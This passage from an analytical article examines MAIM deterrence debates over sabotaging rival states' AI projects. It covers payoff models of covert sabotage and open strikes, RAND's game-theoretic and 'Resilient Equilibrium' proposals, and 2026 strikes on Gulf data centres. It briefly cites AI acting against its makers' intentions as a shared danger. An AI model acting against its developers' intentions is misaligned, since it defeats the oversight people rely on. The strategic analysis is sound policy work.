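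Even a clear and credible threat might not persuade a state to stop. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out that a state loses its programme whether it halts or is attacked, so it may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a rival can threaten particular methods, above all recursion, so a state could give up the most dangerous method and keep everything else. They add that a state that ignored the threat would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. Their argument about giving up one method works only if the state thinks it can still compete without it. If recursion is the quickest way to superintelligence, a state that gives it up keeps much less.

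Mazarr thinks that the MAIM doctrine would itself be dangerous. Each side would study the other's progress with near-paranoid intensity, ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. A side that expected an attack would have a reason to hurry, since reaching superintelligence first might let it prevent the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They are right that two frightened governments would think of sabotage without the doctrine. But a government that had publicly promised to act at a certain point would find it harder to hold back, because doing so would make its promise look empty.

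The two sides also disagree about protecting AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr wants data centres hidden, dispersed and defended. The rule can support either. Suppose that the threatened government thinks its rival more likely to exploit AGI, so that q is 0.4 instead of 0.3:

- **An unprotected project.** Secret sabotage with an s of 0.2 gains 80 at a cost of 40, and an open strike gains 120 at a cost of 110. Sabotage leaves the attacker better off by 40 and the strike by only 10, so it chooses sabotage.
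- **A project protected against sabotage only.** Sabotage now has an s of 0.1 and gains 40 at a cost of 40. The open strike is still worth 10, so the attacker chooses the strike.
- **A project protected against both.** If protection also lowers the open strike's s from 0.3 to 0.25, the strike gains 100 at a cost of 110, and the attacker does nothing.

With q at 0.3, protection against sabotage would have been enough, because the open strike was not worth launching anyway. Partial protection is dangerous only when the rival is frightened enough to use missiles. Mueller argues that protecting most of an industry may achieve little, because an attacker can pick whichever weak point remains, and that private companies will resist paying for more.

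The location of data centres has a similar effect. Delaney lists remote sites among the measures for supporters of MAIM, because rivals could then sabotage a data centre with less loss of life and less risk of escalation. This probably also makes an attack more likely. Mueller mentions the opposite approach of placing such assets near civilians, so that an attack looks more likely to escalate.

### RAND's 2026 proposals

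Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) supports the pessimistic view that sabotage is the natural outcome. It treats the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country gets 3 points if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, the saboteur gets 4 and the victim 1. Each country gains a point by sabotaging whether or not the other does, so both do it and end up with 2 instead of 3.

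In Root's version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. This result assumes that sabotage has few consequences for the saboteur, which is disputed. If expected retaliation took 2 off the saboteur's score in the example, a country would score 2 for sabotaging a peaceful rival and 3 for leaving it alone. Against a hostile rival, it would score 0 for sabotage and 1 for restraint. Restraint would be better in both cases. Whether retaliation is unlikely has to be judged from the arguments about thresholds and attribution.

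Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes, and new "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition usually helps cooperation by letting each side punish the other later. It may help less in a race that one side could win for good, since the winner would not need to fear punishment. The outlook improves when Root adds the accumulating dangers of misuse, of AI acting against its makers' intentions, and of the technology spreading. These dangers threaten both countries and could lead them to cooperate on nonproliferation.

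Two other RAND proposals aim to make sabotage less worthwhile. One is Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, keep up in the technology and make its society better able to withstand AI-related disasters. Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because peace then depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. He admits that promises alone would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other so little.

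The AGI Rideout strategy of Frelinger and Mueller also draws on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry. It calls for a more resilient AI industry and the means to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. In the rule, resilience lowers s for anyone thinking of attacking the United States. Countermeasures lower L for the United States, because a rival's breakthrough would harm it less, and so they reduce its own reason to attack. The strategy does not try to win the race or slow it down. It would help little if AGI brought an advantage too suddenly for countermeasures to keep up. Mazarr's proposal has the same weakness, since he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly.

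### Data centres as targets in other wars

Governments may also attack AI facilities for reasons unrelated to AGI. Mueller warned in 2025 that in a war over Taiwan, for example, the United States or China might attack its opponent's AI industry to put pressure on that country or weaken its economy and armed forces.

Iran's strikes on data centres in the United Arab Emirates in 2026 came alongside its attacks on gas facilities and shipping, which suggests that Iran was trying to raise the economic cost of the war for the United States and its partners. Its security chief later threatened American-owned data centres to deter more American air strikes, not because of what the companies were training. The Emirates have no nuclear weapons, and Iran was already under heavy attack, so it risked little more by adding data centres to its targets.

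The strikes show that at least one government treats commercial data centres as ordinary wartime targets. Wildeford and Delaney had described missile attacks on them as unacceptable under existing norms, and Delaney expected those norms to hold China back in peacetime. He thought attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan.
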